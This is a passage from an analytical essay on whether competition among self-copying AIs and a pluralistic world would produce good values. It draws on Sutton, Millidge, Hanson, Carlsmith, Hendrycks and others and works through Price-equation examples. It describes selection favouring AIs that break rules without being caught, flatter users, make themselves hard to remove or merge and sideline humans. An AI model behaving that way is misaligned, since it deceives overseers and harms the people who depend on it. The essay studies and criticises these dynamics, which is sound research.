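The argument from pluralism is that people with different values can live together by bargaining and voting, while rights protect minorities from the majority. Its proponents expect these arrangements to be more valuable when the population includes enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, because there will be more to disagree about and conflict may do more damage.

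Goldstein and Salib also consider whether liberal societies will make moral progress. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that people will avoid learning moral truths that conflict with what they already want. Goldstein and Salib reply that this avoidance makes it harder for people to spread their own beliefs. A moral visionary can spread his beliefs by preaching to everybody he meets, but he then risks hearing a good argument against them. If he retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs, he may die there without followers.

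This reply works better for people than for AIs that can copy themselves. A human visionary needs followers to carry on his beliefs after he dies. An AI with its own power supply could make ten thousand copies of itself without talking to anyone or changing its beliefs. It would probably have to trade for chips and electricity, but it could do that without discussing ethics. If isolation becomes easy, competition will put less pressure on anyone to listen to others.

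Other writers fear value lock-in, in which a society becomes permanently committed to one set of values. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make this possible by preserving values indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib object that the argument assumes an institution with unchallenged economic and military power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They see elections, individual rights and the separation of powers as ways to prevent one. They may be right about a single ruler, but if ten competing AI companies all used systems from one lineage of models, the same values could spread everywhere without a dominant institution.

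### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib criticise two proposals for the far future as "faint-hearted" liberalism, because the proposals sound liberal in general terms but might require illiberal policies in practice.

The first is viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society that isn't yet ideal but is in a good position to steer itself towards a wonderful future. His hopes for it include material abundance, low risk of catastrophe and better collective decisions, but he leaves many details open. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argues, with reasoning similar to Mill's, that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim at it directly, and that trying to make today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors we can't yet see.

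Under MacAskill's formal definition, however, a viatopia must have an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of well-meaning people who seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of success, in which case society reaches 50% of the best possible value. Keeping markets and democracy would guarantee 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the coup's expected value is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, yet only the coup has any chance of reaching a viatopia by this definition.

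The example shows that maximising the chance of passing a threshold can lead to terrible decisions. But a definition of viatopia needn't be a rule for choosing between gambles, and MacAskill could consistently reject the coup because its expected value is so low. Goldstein and Salib allow for this. They say they aren't certain what he would recommend, and that liberalism may itself be one version of viatopia.

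The second proposal is the long reflection, associated with MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend perhaps many centuries working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. For example, it might wait before settling other stars.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could wait so long. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, and the society would have changed beyond recognition before it finished reflecting. To prevent this, a government might have to ban space settlement and AI development, or even stop modest economic growth. Goldstein and Salib think liberal societies have been doing the long reflection for centuries if it just means that people keep arguing about values while life goes on.

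A defender of the long reflection could answer that it only has to delay a few irreversible decisions, and that a society can grow a great deal without making them. Releasing an AI that can copy itself might require such a delay, because a company can shut down an AI tax adviser that turns out badly but may never be able to recall a self-replicating AI. Ordinary liberal debate will not provide much protection if the release happens before the debate ends.

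A superintelligent AI could also do the reflecting, since it might complete the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if most people disagreed with its conclusions. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, so they prefer to let the AI publish and defend its proposals like anybody else, though they suspect it might fail to persuade many people. Even if the AI discovered a better value, people would have to be convinced of it before it changed how they lived.

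### Sutton on cooperation without a common purpose

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn from rewards by trial and error), defends a world of AIs with different goals on mainly political grounds. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people. In both cases he wants decentralised cooperation and opposes centralised control based on fear. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he finds the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people "eerily similar". His examples include calls to pause AI development, align AIs with people's goals and limit their computing power, which he compares with tariffs, economic sanctions and restrictions on speech.

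His positive argument is that difference is beneficial. The journalists Jin and Yang (2025) report that he told a conference in Shanghai that economies work best when people have different goals and abilities, and that agents with different goals can also benefit each other by cooperating. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that at the same conference he called such cooperation a more sustainable and robust alternative to a common purpose. Suppose an AI wants to map the seabed and a fishing town wants to find fish. The AI can sell its maps to the town for electricity, and neither has to care about the other's goal. Foresight Institute's *SKIM THE MANUAL* similarly recommends building a playing field that can handle deep differences in values instead of trying to agree on one grand strategy.

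Even agents who want the same thing may have reasons to cooperate. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that if two parties each want as many resources as possible and don't mind waiting, every trade between them will benefit one at the other's expense. Goldstein and Salib answer that the parties could still specialise. One civilisation might develop better spacecraft while the other learns to turn matter into computers, and together they could reach and use resources that would otherwise move out of range.

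Sutton thinks that both people and AIs can be evaluators. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton said that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that their goals need not match ours. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. In the society Sutton envisions, each person or AI judges whether a particular agreement serves its own goals, and nobody has to judge whether the society as a whole has good values.

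Patel accepted that parents shouldn't plan their children's whole lives, but thought they should give them good values, and suggested that we do the same for AIs. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. Patel replied that we can teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what true morality is. Sutton was sympathetic to teaching general principles, but added that any change should be voluntary, not imposed. He expects children will still develop values that seem strange to their parents.

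Sutton gives a reason to tolerate many kinds of goals, but not a reason to think that better values spread. He thinks that power and resources will inevitably flow to the most intelligent agents, and that AIs or technologically enhanced humans will therefore succeed us. He acknowledges that this could turn out well or badly.

Inevitable succession is also hard to reconcile with voluntary change. A person can refuse to sell her house to an AI, but on Sutton's account she can't prevent AIs from gaining most of the world's power. The blog Bayesian Investor raises a related objection to the hope that a variety of AIs will provide checks and balances. The AIs might cooperate fairly with one another but, having little need for humans, treat them as an unchecked government would.

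Goldstein and Salib point out that even very unequal parties can gain from trade. An AI that is better than a human at everything may still gain by hiring her for the work at which its advantage is smallest. This explains why the AI might prefer trading with her to ignoring her, but not why it would pay for something it could take. She also needs property rights and somebody able to enforce them against the AI.

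Sutton partly accepts this. BetaKit reports that he admits humans are often bad at cooperating, and according to Jin and Yang he says that cooperation isn't always possible and that we should build institutions to support it. But such institutions have to restrict some of what agents do, as property law restricts theft. Sutton counts limits on computing power as centralised control, while the legislator could defend her cap on copies as a rule that stops any one company from becoming too strong for the others to bargain with.

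## The case that competition among AIs produces good values without human judges

Sutton hopes that AIs with different goals will cooperate, but he gives no reason to expect their values to be good. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of his December 2025 talk, Millidge (2026) argues that competition itself can produce values such as kindness and fairness, so nobody outside it has to judge the results. The economist Robin Hanson instead expects our descendants to have values that we would find strange, with or without AI, and thinks we should let them choose what they become.

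### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge answers a pessimistic argument from "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose ten boats fish the same lake. All ten crews would do better if everyone caught less and the stock recovered, but a crew that holds back alone leaves more fish for the others. So they all fish harder until the lake is empty. Alexander names this kind of trap after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In the blogger Goedecke's account, the only lasting way out is for a single power to take control and force everyone to cooperate.

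AIs might face a severe version of the trap because they can copy themselves quickly. Their numbers could grow until each had barely enough computing power to keep running, a state known as Malthusian competition. An AI that used any of its resources to be kind would then lose to one that used them all to grow.

Millidge doubts this because Malthusian competition is common in nature and hasn't made living things all alike. Plankton compete for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has wiped out the rest. An organism with limited energy can't be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes very common, its rivals also evolve ways to counter it. Harsh competition can therefore preserve variety, but in most runs of the simulated market that charged AI agents by the token, a single lineage took over.

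Plankton presumably have no values, so Millidge turns to human beings. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Human values evolved through harsh competition.
2. Cooperation is a strong way of competing, because a group whose members help one another beats individuals who fight alone.
3. A member can cheat by taking help and giving none, so groups last only if they deal with cheats. Anger makes people punish them, and envy makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to punish.
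4. Children don't know these rules at birth, so adults teach them. Over generations, people turn the lessons into general ideas such as honour and justice, and build institutions such as liberal democracy that let large numbers of people work together despite their disagreements.
5. Little of this is peculiar to humans. Many animals show affection and curiosity, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. AIs that compete under similar conditions may therefore arrive at similar values.

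This goes further than Hayek's account of moral rules, because it suggests that a villager might keep a rule he could gain by breaking, since his neighbours would get angry if he broke it.

A calculation from game theory shows how selfish agents can come to cooperate. Suppose two AIs regularly swap storage for computing time. If both deliver what they promised, each gains 3. If one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single swap, cheating pays more whatever the other AI does. But suppose that after every swap there is a probability p of another one, and that neither AI will ever again deliver to a partner that has cheated it. Then each can expect:

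- 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p) if it always delivers
- 5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p) if it always cheats

An AI gains at least as much by delivering as by not delivering when p is ½ or more. So two AIs that care only about their own gains have a reason to be honest if they will probably meet again. Millidge prefers a more forgiving strategy, in which an agent resumes cooperating once its partner does.

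### When AIs might not follow the same path

Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and he describes several ways in which AIs might depart from them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can join forces against a bully | One AI may become much stronger than the others |
| Mutual gains | Agents with directly opposed goals have nothing to trade | An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have few deals to make |
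| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist for this purpose | AIs may read one another's internal states, which would make deception very hard |
| Memory and reputation | Cheating is cheap if nobody remembers it | AIs may remember far better than people do |
| Communication | Agents need it to negotiate | AIs may share thoughts directly, and may merge instead of trading |
| Limited computation | Agents that can't work out every case need general rules | AIs may be able to calculate each time whether cheating pays |

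Better memory and communication would help AIs cooperate but wouldn't necessarily give them good values, as the condition about computation shows. Suppose a delivery AI could steal a parcel worth £100, but would lose £5,000 of business if anyone caught it. If the chance of getting caught is 3%, the expected loss is £150, so it delivers the parcel. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is £50, so it steals the parcel. An AI with a firm rule against stealing would deliver the parcel in both cases. Millidge thinks AIs that calculate might keep cooperating, perhaps for ever, but wouldn't have values in the moral philosophers' sense.

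The condition about power may be even harder to meet. Millidge points out that an AI can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others together, so a coalition could still restrain it. But he also argues that some of the old restraints on power may disappear. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land risked the general trying to become pharaoh himself. An AI could reduce that risk by sending a copy of itself and staying in constant contact with it. Millidge accepts that AIs might merge into a single mind, and that we couldn't then return to a world of many minds.

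He hopes that such a mind would have fairly good values, because it would have to offer newcomers terms they could accept before they joined. A commenter on Millidge's talk suggested a less appealing bargain, in which a large mind that wants paperclips merges with a newcomer that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power. The merged mind could care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both might gain, but on those terms people would count only in proportion to their bargaining power.

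This gives the legislator an unexpected argument for her cap. If cooperative values evolve only among agents of roughly equal power, limiting how many copies any one company can run may help maintain the rough equality that Millidge's argument depends on.

### A small test with language models

An early experiment met several of these conditions. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, published in 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game in which one agent chose how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient got double that amount. All the agents did well if they all gave, but each could keep more for itself by giving nothing. Agents saw how their partners had behaved recently. The richer half survived into the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies.

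Over ten generations, societies of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more on average than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those running on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes also tried letting agents pay to punish one another, and only the Claude societies gained from it. Results varied from run to run, even among societies built on the same model.

All three models are long out of date, so their ranking matters less than how much their results differed. The agents had similar power, a reputation to protect and much to gain from giving, yet some societies learned to cooperate and others mostly didn't. Much of the difference must have come from what developers had already trained into the models. The game also had no outsiders for the agents to exploit together, so we can't infer from even the most generous society how its members would have treated people.

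### Cooperation without care

Another commenter objects that acting like a friend because it is useful differs from caring about someone for her own sake. The commenter thinks Millidge confuses this with the difference between following a habit and calculating each time what would be useful. The commenter argues that people quickly drop useful habits that stop being useful, and gives the example of asking parents for lifts as a child, then giving it up soon after it stopped working. Likewise, an AI that cooperates out of habit may betray its partners a little later than one that calculates, but neither cares about them for their own sake.

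Human friendship shows that competition can produce real care. Our ancestors may have gained by making friends, but a woman who sits with a dying friend isn't expecting anything in return. Competition among AIs might do the same. If AIs could read one another's reasoning, they might refuse to deal with any AI that would cheat when it stood to gain, which would give sincere cooperators an advantage. But they might also decide that an AI they can watch closely is safe to deal with, even if it cares little about them.

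Even if AIs develop sincere care, it might not extend to humans. One commenter on the talk accepts that AIs could develop something like trust and affection, but sees no reason to be confident that these would include humans or that the AIs would experience them. Companies usefully keep agreements and guard their reputations, but the commenter thinks a world containing only companies would be dead. Another person pointed out that people learned to cooperate with others of similar power, and that our record with other species is not encouraging. A farmer who needs his neighbours' goodwill may be scrupulously honest with them and still keep ten thousand hens in cages, because he doesn't need the hens' goodwill to get their eggs.

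Millidge concedes that cooperation among AIs doesn't have to involve humans, and he tentatively suggests two remedies. People could connect their brains to computers and take part directly in the AIs' society. Developers could also align as many AIs as possible, so that these would band together against the rest. The aligned AIs could experiment with quite different values, he says, as long as the values they shared were good enough for humans. This second remedy may appeal to a decentralist, but it no longer relies on competition to produce good values, because developers have to put them in first and somebody has to check that the shared ones are good enough.

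The title of Millidge's talk refers only to "recognizable" values, and values can be recognisable without being good. European gentlemen once killed one another in duels over insults. We can recognise their sense of honour, and it may have discouraged cheating, but few of us want it back. According to a further comment, AI values may not be even that familiar. Evolution could have given social, tool-using animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

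One critic told Millidge that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He said that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but not always or systematically, because the result depends on the circumstances. The decentralist needs a stronger claim, since her third premise says that better value systems *tend* to spread. Millidge supports that premise only under conditions that AIs may well not meet.

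### Hanson on our strange descendants

Hanson (2012) doesn't need AI values to resemble ours as closely. Commenting on Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about superhuman AI, he argued that human values have always changed, and have changed faster when human abilities grew faster. If change speeds up while lifespans stay the same, the old will more often face a powerful younger generation whose values they dislike. He saw the fear of superhuman AI as an extreme case of this conflict.

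His post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human culture is very flexible, that over the last 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the speed, a shift in values that used to take a thousand years would take twenty. Our descendants would therefore soon be "unaligned" with us even if nobody built another AI.

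In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that we should treat AIs as our descendants too. He says we are teaching them to express and value things such as friendship, music, law and liberty, and he expects them to pass these on to the AIs they help build. He compares people who would stop AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. He points out that there is no rival population to be hostile to before anyone lives in space. He also calls it an evolutionary mistake to fight our own descendants because they seem strange.

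But an evolutionary mistake isn't necessarily a mistake in any other sense. A couple who adopt a child instead of having one of their own may be making an evolutionary mistake, but that gives them no reason to change their minds. Under Popper's distinction between facts and decisions, even if a particular kind of AI outcompetes the others, we still have to decide whether to side with it.

Hanson has better arguments, from fairness and from learning. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson for his own position. Hanson said that we should let our descendants choose what they become, as we choose for ourselves, and that our ancestors took the same risk with us. He also imagined people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like, or thinking about computers for twenty years before building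 any. He doubted they would have come up with much, because we learn about many things only by doing them.

Mill would have agreed with the last point. But the people who built and used early computers could see what was wrong with them and make better ones, whereas a change in values also changes the standard by which people judge the experiment. If a society raised its children to despise music, their grandchildren would probably not say that the experiment had failed.

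Hanson also has little trust in people's ability to judge such changes in advance. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If change has been good on the whole, he thinks that is partly because most people didn't foresee it. He now fears that people have seen enough of AI to stop it, and that they will then stop the next big change, and so on until progress ends. His distrust has some merit, because these voters would be rejecting a way of life they knew only from a description, whereas Mill's competent judges had experienced both of the ways of life they compared.

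In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson thought that delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* replies that a pause can be temporary. If our descendants have a billion years, we can take more than the next ten to decide whether to let their values drift, and the question may become easier to answer in that time. The commenter's argument is stronger if people would use the pause to learn something, but Hanson's worry that nobody would ever end it is also reasonable.

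### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reads Hanson as claiming that AIs will be more like us than people worried about AI expect, and that future humans will be less like us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to support the first claim. Developers will train AIs to fit into a human economy, but that doesn't mean the AIs will have human values.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases a stronger version of this objection from a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict from human evolution that people would like sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. Similarly, an AI that behaves kindly in every job we give it today may want something quite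 different once it has far more power.

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law will keep protecting people when AIs hold most of the hard power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by comparing AIs to clever people, who could in theory join forces against everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided, with humans and AIs on both sides of most conflicts. Another commenter replies that such divisions make a takeover less likely if many of the AIs are reliably aligned, but that otherwise the result could look much like a takeover to us.

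The second claim interests Carlsmith more. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Hanson is right that human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, even without AI. People who care about the future would then have a reason to control it more. They wouldn't have to make today's opinions permanent, since they could leave room for any moral progress they would endorse on reflection.

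Hanson might point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't try to make us more like them. But Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad to have been given their own values rather than others. Even creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. For example, Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could persuade him that it was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

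Hanson can't make much use of this answer, because he thinks values have changed for reasons that had little to do with argument. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that the average ancient Greek would see a lot of good in our world once the shock had passed. Hanson replies that many of them would dislike things such as our neglect of their gods and our lack of respect for our elders. If Mowshowitz is right, we have some reason to hope that we would approve of our descendants too. But on Hanson's view, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after full reflection, so he still has to explain why we should accept descendants who might horrify us in the same way.

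Carlsmith admits that he is uneasy about controlling the values of people who don't exist yet, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem. But Millidge's best evidence is that competition produced human kindness and that we are glad it did. Carlsmith's point about gratitude also weakens this evidence, because we might have been just as glad if competition had made us cruel.

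## The case that selection without judges favours only what spreads

Millidge thinks competition made humans kind because kindness was useful. Critics of unguided competition can accept this and still object that the same competition will remove kindness if it stops being useful. They think good values spread only as far as they help their carriers multiply, unless someone who can recognise good values has some control over what multiplies. An equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, makes this argument exact.

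### Three lineages and one equation

Take a population of AI lineages that copy themselves faithfully, so that every copy has the same value system as its original. In its simple form, the Price equation is:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is a score for how good a lineage's value system is. The lineage's fitness, w, is the number of copies in the next round for each copy in this one. A bar means an average, so w̄ is average fitness and Δz̄ is the change in average score from one round to the next.

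The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if better lineages tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. When the lineages are equally common, we calculate it by multiplying each lineage's difference from the average value by its difference from the average fitness, then averaging the results. Dividing by average fitness removes the effect of overall growth. If every lineage doubled its fitness, the next round would have twice as many AIs, but in the same proportions.

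Suppose three equally common AI lineages score 10, 6 and 2 for how good their values are, so the average is 6. Each lineage's growth might depend on evaluators who recognise and reward good values, or on how much electricity and computing power it can capture.

| | Value | Fitness set by evaluators | Fitness set by resource capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best lineage | 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Middle lineage | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
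| Worst lineage | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average value after one round | | 7.33 | 5.47 |

With evaluators in charge, the covariance is (4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 + −4 × −0.5) ÷ 3 = 1.33. Average fitness is 1, so average value rises from 6 to 7.33. With resource capture, the covariance is (4 × −0.2 + 0 × 0 + −4 × 0.2) ÷ 3 = −0.53, and average value falls to 5.47. If those fitnesses stayed the same for ten rounds, the worst lineage would grow to 85% of the population and average value would fall to about 2.7, even though no AI would be worse than its ancestors.

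Evaluators don't need complete control to prevent this. If fitness is a weighted mix of the two columns, and evaluators have weight a, average value rises when:

1.33a − 0.53(1 − a) > 0

This holds when a is above 2/7, or about 29%. The threshold is low because these evaluators are good judges, who make the best lineage grow three times as fast as the worst. If they could barely tell the lineages apart, and set fitness at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, a would have to be above two thirds.

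If the legislator in the same example caps copying so that no lineage can grow, no fitness can exceed 1. Under resource capture, average value then falls to 5.71 instead of 5.47. With evaluators in charge, it rises to 6.8 instead of 7.33, because the cap also stops the best lineage from growing. So the decentralist is right that a cap can slow improvement, provided good judges are driving the growth.

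The equation can't settle whether they are. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, calls it a tautology and points out that we can fill in the numbers only after the copying has happened. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, thinks it is useful mainly as a general theory of selection, not as a way of predicting evolution. The equation works for any score, so somebody still has to decide what counts as a good value system. But it does show that, when copying is faithful, the decentralist's third premise requires better lineages to grow faster and some reason to expect this to continue.

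### When copies differ from their originals

Developers rarely copy an AI system faithfully when they make the next version, so the full equation adds a second term:

Δz̄ = [cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] ÷ w̄

The term d is the average difference between a lineage's value and the value of its copies. E(w × d) averages these differences across lineages, giving more weight to faster-growing lineages.

Biologists can usually ignore this term, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations don't favour any useful direction. But people often change what they learn, and many change it in the same way. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In one version, the singers with the most unpredictable songs had the most prestige and attracted the most pupils, so selection favoured complicated songs. But the pupils forgot some of the surprising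 notes and replaced them with more obvious ones. This had a larger effect than the prestige, so songs became simpler in every generation.

*Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the same two terms to things that people write or build together online, separating selection from contributors' deliberate changes. With AI, the second term covers retraining and redesign. Suppose resource capture still determines the fitness of the three lineages, but every developer raises their system's value by one point when making new copies. Average value then rises to 6.47, even though selection is pushing it down. If only the developer of the best lineage makes the improvement, the average falls to 5.73, because that lineage is shrinking and few copies benefit.

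Deliberate redesign can therefore do what the evaluators did in the first example. But the developers have to know which changes are improvements, and the decentralist starts from the premise that no one knows in advance which AI values are best. A modest version of that premise is compatible with redesign, because a developer, acting as one of the judges, may be able to recognise and correct a fault without knowing what the ideal system would be.

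### Nature, weeds and working all the time

Mill rejected the idea that an outcome is good because nobody interfered with it. In "Nature", published in 1874 after his death, he distinguishes two meanings of "nature". If nature is everything that happens, people can't help following it. If it is only what happens without human intervention, following it would be irrational, because every useful action changes the course of nature. It would also be immoral, because nature routinely does to people what we hang or imprison one another for doing. Mill wrote the essay before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, so he wasn't thinking of natural selection.

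T. H. Huxley, the biologist who became Darwin's best-known public defender, complained in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 Oxford lecture, that the word "fittest" sounds like "best", when what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought social progress means resisting this kind of selection at every step, so that the people who survive are the ethically best and not merely the fittest.

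A year later Huxley added an introduction comparing a society to a garden, where delicate plants live only because someone pulls up the weeds. Yet he didn't want anyone to decide which people should have children, because he thought nobody was intelligent enough to choose. He preferred to improve the conditions in which people live. Huxley gives some support to both sides, since he thought that selection without a judge wouldn't produce good people and that no judge could be trusted to breed them.

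In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to people who have copied their minds into software. In one scenario, they replace more and more of their thinking with specialised programs that do it better. If consciousness isn't efficient, competition may eventually remove it, leaving a rich and complicated economy with nobody to enjoy it. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, humour and art, because a mind that works all the time can pay for more copies of itself.

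Bostrom suggests that people enjoy some of these things because they once helped our ancestors display their health and intelligence. If a mind could prove its abilities with less effort, say by letting others inspect it, telling jokes might become a waste of time. In the Price equation, the covariance between joking and reproductive success would then have changed from positive to negative, although nobody's standards had changed. Bostrom thinks the only remedy under some conditions would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which minds can multiply.

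In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander illustrates the point with rats on an island. While food is plentiful, the rats have time to make art. When the island fills up, a few rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and their descendants take over. He gives four reasons why human life isn't already this bad: people have had resources to spare, bodies have physical limits (even a slave owner has to let his slaves sleep), companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three, so he puts his hopes in coordination.

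### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied this reasoning to AI agents. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. By "selfish" he means that the behaviour helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can. It may behave identically for months, but sooner or later it will be able to profit from breaking the law without getting caught. If companies copy whatever earns the most, they will copy the second AI.

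Evaluators can make this worse if they reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by being useful or merely by seeming useful, for example by telling users what they already believe. An AI can also spread by becoming hard to remove. A company that needs to save money will probably switch off a system that is easy to remove before one that is tied into its payroll, customer records and security.

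He then considers whether AIs might be altruistic towards us for the reasons that animals and people are altruistic towards one another:

- **Reciprocity** gives an AI a reason to help us only while we have something worth offering in return.
- **Kin selection**, which favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes, would lead AIs to favour one another. He notes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs.
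- **Group selection** would favour groups that contain people only if people made those groups more effective than groups made up entirely of AIs.
- **Moral reasoning** would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths turn out to be good for humans, and if AIs act on them.

Hendrycks defines "selfish" so broadly that his conclusion that selection favours selfishness is partly true by definition. On his account, a bee that dies defending its hive is selfish from the point of view of the information it shares with its relatives. Similarly, an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody unemployed is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. He still has to show that the AIs that spread will be bad for people, and the example of the two companies supports this much better than the definition does.

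One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests the opposite. Microsoft gave its browser, Internet Explorer, a large advantage by making it hard to remove and requiring it for certain websites. But it became slow and insecure, and users moved to browsers such as Google's Chrome, which had better features. The better product spread because users could see the difference and switch in a few minutes. Hendrycks also discusses Nazism, which people spread eagerly even though it led to the deaths of millions of Germans as well as of its intended victims. Plenty of people were able to judge Nazism, so having judges isn't enough to make good values spread.

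Hendrycks recommends more research on AI safety, no legal rights for AIs for the next several decades, and cooperation among companies and countries to remove the competitive pressure. The last is much more radical than a cap on copying.

### Whether anyone chooses the future

Competition can also lead to outcomes people never wanted, even without making anyone selfish. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future, not necessarily a bad one, that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

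Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity.

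He describes three conditions that could allow people to choose:

- A **world government** could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants in the long run.
- **Strong coordination** among many parties could do the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the water into numbered places, drawing lots for them and moving along one place each day. They enforced the system themselves.
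- **Strong defensive advantage** would let a community ignore its competitors. The Andaman islanders, for example, could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 60%, the chance of no strong coordination without a world government at 50%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage without either at 70%. They should then put the chance of an evolutionary future at no less than 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%, assuming that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AIs first. Assadi gives no estimate himself, but wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence that at least one of the conditions will hold.

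A decentralist can reply that competition for customers isn't an evolutionary future in this sense. Assadi agrees, provided people set up the competition deliberately and for a purpose. But those people could make a limit on copying one of its rules, so the decentralist can't reject the limit just because it restricts competition.

The remedies have dangers too. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government would have no outside world to compare itself with, so its rulers would see no evidence of a better way to live. Mill and Popper would both have feared this. Assadi thinks coordination among many parties may be more promising, though he suspects that deliberate attempts to stop competition may achieve little if it really does shape history.

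### How strong the selection is

Selection may be too weak to matter. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks probably makes them less competitive. Religions and constitutions can also keep, for centuries, features that give their followers no obvious advantage. He accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does.

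He gives two reasons why this may not last. First, most people today live well above subsistence, so they can do things that don't help them compete. If economic growth reaches a limit while the population keeps growing, they may lose that freedom. Second, technology now changes so quickly that a practice may stop being useful before it has driven out the alternatives. If technology settled down, the most competitive practices would have time to drive out the rest.

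AIs might not need to wait for that, because they can go through many generations in the time people take to raise one. Hendrycks expects selection to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, differ from one another and compete intensely. He accepts that showing these conditions won't hold would be a good answer to his argument.

A decentralist who wants AI systems to differ and compete, so that better values can drive out worse ones, needs selection to be strong and to favour the right lineages. It is therefore awkward for them to answer that selection is too weak to spread bad values, because it would then probably be too weak to spread good ones too.

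### Whether success stays linked to value

A company has to please its customers to succeed in a market, so there is some link between value and success. Assadi allows that there may be a more general link, since the world contains many good things and evolution produced much of it. But he sees no reason to assume that the correlation is perfect, because fitness and moral worth are different properties. He adds that the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, so even a fairly strong link could leave most of the possible value unrealized.

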